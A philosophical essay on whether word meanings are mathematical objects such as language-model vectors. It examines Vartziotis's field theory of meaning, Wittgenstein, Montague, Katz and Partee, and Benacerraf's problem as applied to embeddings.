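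Philosophers who think that meanings are abstract objects have their own reason to reject premise 3. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that logic was a branch of psychology. The logician Gottlob Frege objected that this confused what is true with what people take to be true. The linguist Partee (2020) recounts this objection in her history of the field in *Language and Logic*. It also applies to arguments from hidden states, because inferring what meaning is from how a model processes it is the same mistake as inferring it from how a mind does. Philosophers who follow Frege would therefore need a better argument that meaning is mathematical.

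### Words as gravitational fields

Vartziotis had the idea for his theory before modern language models existed. In 2012 he published a commentary on remarks by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which he compared language to "a floating net" and gave each word its own gravitational field. He called this a *Lexfeld*, or lexical field, and the combined field of a phrase a *Lingofeld*. His paper of January 2026 turns the image into equations. If q is a point in the space of meanings, the strength of a word's field there is

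L(q) = S × G(distance from q to the word)

where S is the word's own strength and G is a function that decreases with distance. The field of a two-word phrase is

field(q) = L₁(q) + L₂(q) + κ × L₁(q) × L₂(q) × K(distance between the words)

where κ is a constant and K is another function of distance. Longer phrases have a term like the last one for every pair of words, and further terms for every three. Vartziotis compares the resulting "three-word problem" to the problem in physics of predicting how three bodies move under each other's gravity.

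Suppose that at some point the field of "horse" has a strength of 0.6, the field of "race" has a strength of 0.5, and κ × K is 0.4. The field of "horse race" then has a strength of 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.22. Swapping the two words gives the same result at every point, so "horse race" and "race horse" have the same field, although one is a race and the other is a horse. Real language evidently needs more complicated interactions, a possibility Vartziotis allows for.

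As evidence, Vartziotis cites the well-known result from language models that king − man + woman ≈ queen, which he interprets as changing the masculine part of a field while keeping the royal part. The sum can be quite far from "queen" and still count as a match, because the usual test excludes the three words in the question as answers. Suppose "king" is at (5, 5), "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2) and "queen" at (6, 7). The sum is (5, 6), which is closer to "king" than to "queen", so the test returns "queen" only because it excludes "king".

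Still, the arithmetic works far better than chance on many words. People use "king" and "queen" differently in some of the same ways that they use "man" and "woman" differently, and subtracting the vectors captures this. This is good evidence for the modelling claim. But some sums of vectors match no known meaning, such as three times "king" minus half of "Tuesday". A defender of the identity claim could say that only some vectors are meanings, but would then need something besides the arithmetic to determine which.

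Vartziotis also argues that attention approximates the interaction of fields. He compares the weight that one word gives another to their interaction divided by the sum of all the interactions. Any set of attention weights fits this description, because we can define each interaction as equal to the weight. The match would be impressive if the theory had fixed the interaction function in advance, but one of the limitations Vartziotis lists is that the theory has no principled way to choose this function.

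One of the tests he leaves to future work is about reading. Seeing one word can help people recognise a related one, and the size of this effect should follow the strength of the interaction between the two fields. Most theories of word meaning predict some effect of this kind, so a useful test would have to compare exact strengths, and someone would first have to choose the functions.

### Slabs, series and greetings

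Vartziotis presents his theory as an alternative to the later Wittgenstein, who held that for most purposes a word's meaning is its use. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Knowing what "slab" means in this small language is being able to take part in the activity, which Wittgenstein called a language game.

Vartziotis is inconsistent about how much of this he accepts. A table in the paper lists language games as "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products with no influence of their own. In the text, however, he calls mathematical structure and social practice complementary, and he concludes that language games set the boundary conditions for the fields. Boundary conditions do have an influence of their own, just as a drum's frame helps to determine the note by holding the skin. If social practice does the same for meaning, the equations describe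 what follows from the practice.

The table also traces rule-following to "mathematical necessity", where Wittgenstein traced it to social practice. Wittgenstein's own example makes this hard to accept. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil has correctly followed a different rule:

next number = n + 2 if n is below 1,000, and n + 4 otherwise

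This rule is mathematically sound. The pupil has made a mistake because the teacher, and everyone else, uses "add two" for the other rule. Mathematics determines what follows from each rule, but not which rule the words express. Similarly, many functions would fit every past use of the word "dog" but give different results for the next case.

Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, gives examples in which social practice is especially important. Learning what "hello" means is learning when to say it and what for. Someone who promises to plant two elms in your garden can't keep the promise by planting beeches, even if they don't know how the trees differ, because "elm" doesn't refer to beeches in the shared language they are speaking.

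Mathematics can still be useful for describing such words. A function could map social situations to suitable greetings, and language models have presumably learned something like it. But if people started saying "hello" when they left, that function would be wrong, even though its mathematics had not changed.

### Temperatures and beliefs

People use numbers to describe things that aren't numbers. A room can be at 20 degrees Celsius, and 20 is an even number, but the room's heat is neither even nor odd. When we measure something, we match some features of the numbers to features of the thing and ignore the rest.

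Comparing scales can show which features of a description to ignore. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" doesn't describe the heat. The steps between temperatures are equal on both scales, so their equality does describe the heat. Researchers face the same problem with angles between hidden states, because some of these angles depend on the choice of description.

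The philosopher Donald Davidson applied this idea to the mind. When we say that someone believes it will rain, we use a sentence to keep track of that person's mental state, much as we use a number to keep track of a room's temperature. The person needn't have the sentence inside them, any more than the room has a number inside it. Robert Matthews later developed the comparison at length in *The Measure of Mind*.

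The comparison applies even to the language model. A chip holds patterns of electrical charge, and engineers describe those patterns with numbers. Calling the hidden state a vector is already a convenient way to index something physical. Using the same vector to describe the meaning of "dog" adds a second description, and neither description requires the thing it describes to be a vector.

This is a good reason to reject the move from "vectors describe meaning well" to "meanings are vectors", but it doesn't show that meanings aren't vectors. Physicists can say what a thermometer's numbers measure because they have a theory of heat as the motion of molecules. Nobody has an equally well-established theory of what the vectors measure. The best candidates are how people use words, what would make their sentences true, and how the words connect with their thoughts. If the vectors turned out to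 measure none of these, someone could reasonably suggest that meanings are more like the thermometer's numbers than like the heat.

### Montague's functions

The claim that meaning is itself mathematical is older than language models, and there are better arguments for it than their success. Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague set out to treat English as a formal language. He considered its study part of mathematics rather than psychology. His theory represents a declarative sentence as a function that takes a possible world (a complete way things might be) and a time, and gives 1 if the sentence is true in that world at that time and 0 if it is false.

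The functions for sentences are built from simpler parts. Suppose the people who walk are John and Mary, and the people who sing are John and Ann. The meaning of "walks and sings" is the overlap of the two sets, which contains only John, so "John walks and sings" is true. Everyone in the overlap of two sets is also in the first set, no matter who walks or sings. The theory therefore predicts that "John walks and sings" entails "John walks", and it predicts many other inferences in the same way.

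Montague could also explain why "The temperature is ninety" and "The temperature is rising" don't imply that ninety is rising. In his analysis, "the temperature" corresponds to a function that gives a number for each world and time, and "rising" describes that function rather than its present value, ninety.

It is less clear that Montague thought meanings really were such functions. He defined meanings as "those entities that serve as interpretations of expressions", which leaves room for other things that could serve the same role. Partee (1980), in *Montague Grammar and Issues of Psychological Reality*, compares him to a mathematician who studies several geometries without asking which one fits physical space. On that reading, developing the mathematics is separate from asking whether it is true of English.

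The theory has a well-known problem if it says that a sentence's meaning is its function, not just that the function describes the meaning. "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every possible world, and so is Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Both sentences therefore have the same function, which gives 1 for every possible world. They would then mean the same thing, and anyone who believed one would believe the other. But mathematicians understood Fermat's claim for more than 300 years without knowing whether it was true.

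One solution is to build the meanings of the parts into the meaning of the whole, so that "Green grass is green" and "White snow is white" differ in meaning. This still doesn't distinguish "woodchuck" from "groundhog", two names for the same animal, although someone could wonder whether woodchucks are groundhogs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts that logically equivalent sentences have the same meaning and tries to explain the apparent differences another way. Partee (2011), in *Formal Semantics*, considers the problem deep and unsolved, but doubts that it undermines what the theory gets right about ordinary sentences.

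Partee's attitude makes sense for a model, which can be useful even if it fails in places, but an identity can't have exceptions. If two sentences differ in meaning but are assigned the same function, the meaning of at least one of them isn't that function.

### Is English in space and time?

The philosopher Jerrold Katz made the identity claim more directly. Katz and the linguist Paul Postal thought that linguistics, like mathematics, had three options, which Israel (1991) lists in *Katz and Postal on Realism in Linguistics* as nominalism, conceptualism and realism. Nominalists think that sentences are physical things, such as sounds and ink marks. Conceptualists, such as Noam Chomsky, think that they are psychological. Katz and Postal were realists, who think that sentences are abstract objects with no location in space or time, like the square root of two.

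One of their arguments starts from the number of sentences in English. "Very nice" is English, and so is "very very nice", and it seems we could keep adding "very" forever and still be speaking English. So English has infinitely many sentences, but people will only ever produce finitely many sounds and marks. Brains are finite too, so most of these sentences can't be in anyone's head.

Nefdt (2018), in *Languages and other abstract structures*, has some sympathy for realism but points out a gap in this argument. If a language is an abstract object, its grammar rules specify it exactly, as the rules of logic specify which formulas are correct, and they do generate infinitely many sentences. But if a language is part of the physical world, the rules only model it, and the infinity may be a feature of the model rather than the language. The argument therefore works best for people who already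 accept its conclusion. We also don't need infinity to explain why people keep producing new sentences. Nefdt borrows an example from Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who estimate that there are around 10³⁴ possible Japanese haiku, a finite number that poets will never exhaust.

Another argument is that it is impossible for a bachelor to be married, whereas any fact about brains could have been different. Katz and Postal concluded that a theory of brains couldn't account for such necessary truths. A conceptualist can answer that even if "Bachelors are unmarried" expresses a necessary truth, the fact that it expresses that truth is contingent, because English speakers could easily have used the word "bachelor" for something else.

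Even if Katz was right that meanings are abstract objects, that wouldn't settle which mathematics describes them. He represented meanings with bundles of "semantic markers", not vectors, and Partee recalls that formal semanticists found this theory just as inadequate after he became a Platonist as before.

### Mathematics or psychology?

Partee's 1979 paper "Semantics: Mathematics or Psychology?" addresses a conflict between Montague and Chomsky over what a theory of meaning is about. She had studied with Chomsky and was combining his approach to grammar with Montague's approach to meaning. To know English perfectly as Montague describes it, a speaker would have to be able to conceive of every possible world in complete detail. Partee gave God as an example of such a speaker. Real speakers often can't tell whether one sentence follows from another, so either Montague was wrong about meaning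 or people don't fully know their own language.

Partee describes two responses. Michael Dummett and others held that a theory of meaning has to be a theory of what speakers can do, so Montague was wrong. Hilary Putnam and David Lewis separated what determines the truth of our sentences from our ability to work it out. Someone can know the rules of logic without being able to recognise everything that follows from them.

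Putnam couldn't tell the elms and beeches apart, and he also used them to argue that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what their words mean. *Lexical Semantics in Formal Semantics* (2016) points out that a speaker's unconscious knowledge seems to settle the syntax of their language, but may not settle what their words mean.

Partee, who did as much as anyone to spread the mathematical approach to semantics, thought by 2020 that her title's choice between mathematics and psychology was a false one. She adopted Stalnaker's comparison that meanings are in the head the way footprints are in the sand. The dent is in the sand, but it is a footprint only because a foot made it. Likewise, a mental state can be in a speaker's head and have its content because of how it relates to the world. Semantics can then be a branch of psychology and still use Montague's mathematics, which is a claim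 about how to model meaning.

Stainton thinks words are hybrids with physical, mental, abstract and social sides. "Cat" has a sound, and English speakers hear its final "t" as the same consonant even when the sound waves are quite different. It is also a type that can occur any number of times, and shared norms govern its use. Postal objects that nothing can be both inside and outside space and time. One could avoid this objection by saying that linguists study four kinds of fact about language, without claiming that a single object has all four kinds of property. Mathematics could then describe all four kinds of fact, though only the abstract ones would be about mathematical objects.

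### Which vector is the meaning of "dog"?

In 1965, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a problem for the view that numbers are sets. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. Both of these methods start with the empty set as 0:

| Number | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0} | {0} |
| 2 | {0, 1} | {1} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {2} |

Arithmetic works equally well whether numbers are defined as sets by von Neumann's method or by Zermelo's. But 1 is a member of 3 by von Neumann's method and not by Zermelo's, and no fact about numbers could determine which is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets at all.

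Vectors have the same problem on a larger scale. Llama 3 and GPT-3 use vectors of different lengths, so they can't have the same vector for "dog". Each model also has a different hidden state for the word at every layer and in every sentence, and another training run would have produced different ones. If one of these vectors is the meaning of "dog", the others aren't, and it's very unlikely that Llama 3 happens to contain the right one.

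Montague's functions have the same problem. In the simplest analysis of "John walks", the name stands for a person, and the sentence is true if John is a member of the set of walkers. Montague preferred to let "John" stand for the set of all John's properties, so that names would work like phrases such as "every man". The sentence is then true if walking is a member of that set. Both analyses make the sentence true in the same circumstances, but they differ in what is a member of what.

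The natural reply is that the meaning is the structure that all these versions share. Philosophers of mathematics such as Stewart Shapiro and Michael Resnik say this about numbers. For them, 3 is the position after 2 in a structure that both methods have, rather than any particular set. Nefdt extends the idea to languages, which he regards as structures that exist independently of anyone's mind. On this view, the meaning of "dog" would be a position that Llama and GPT-3 each represent with a different vector.

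This is the best version of the identity claim, but it works less well for words than for numbers. The two ways of building numbers have exactly the same arithmetic, so the structure they share is clear. Language models match only roughly, and their agreement depends on whether researchers compare neighbours or distances and on how many neighbours they count. Each choice gives a different shared structure, so Benacerraf's question still applies, now to which of these structures is the meaning.

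The reply also turns the identity claim into a version of the structural claim in which the structure is an abstract object. It therefore has the same problem of explaining what connects the structure to dogs rather than to something else with the same structure.

### Could hidden states count as evidence?

Grindrod separates what a theory of meaning is about from what counts as evidence for it. A theory could describe an abstract system and still draw on evidence from psychology, because we would expect competent speakers to have internalised the system in some way. For Grindrod, a mind or machine *implements* a theory if its parts and processes correspond to those in the theory. Such a correspondence is some evidence for the theory, though other evidence could outweigh it.

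He suggests that language models can provide evidence of this kind, even if they are only models of something that understands language. For example, radical contextualists hold that the meaning of any sentence can vary with its context. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore objected that communication would then be impossible. This objection would look weaker if a machine worked as the contextualists describe and could still do much of what communication requires. Hidden states could therefore help linguists choose between theories of how words and contexts combine.

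The identity claim is harder to test, because it concerns what these theories are about. Suppose researchers found that models handle context exactly as one theory predicts. Katz could say that the models had learned an abstract system, Chomsky that they resembled a human mind in this respect, and Wittgenstein that they had picked up a pattern of use. A finding favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view, and this one could be equally likely under all three.

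Abstract objects make the difficulty worse, because they don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* treats this kind of worry about how we could know of things outside space and time as the most important argument against abstract objects. Training changes a model's weights in response to text, and people wrote that text because of events in their lives. If there were no abstract meanings but people had written the same sentences, the weights would be the same.

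A Platonist can reply that we believe in numbers because our best scientific theories need them, and that the best theory of meaning may turn out to need vectors. This would be a reason to believe that vectors exist, but not that meanings are vectors, since the theory of heat also needs numbers and heat isn't a number.

Experiments can still count against particular versions of the identity claim. For example, if competent models turned out to share very little geometry, that would count against the claim that meaning is the geometry they all share. Finding that they share a great deal would support the claim only weakly, because models that learned from the same human habits of speech would probably have similar geometries whatever meaning is.
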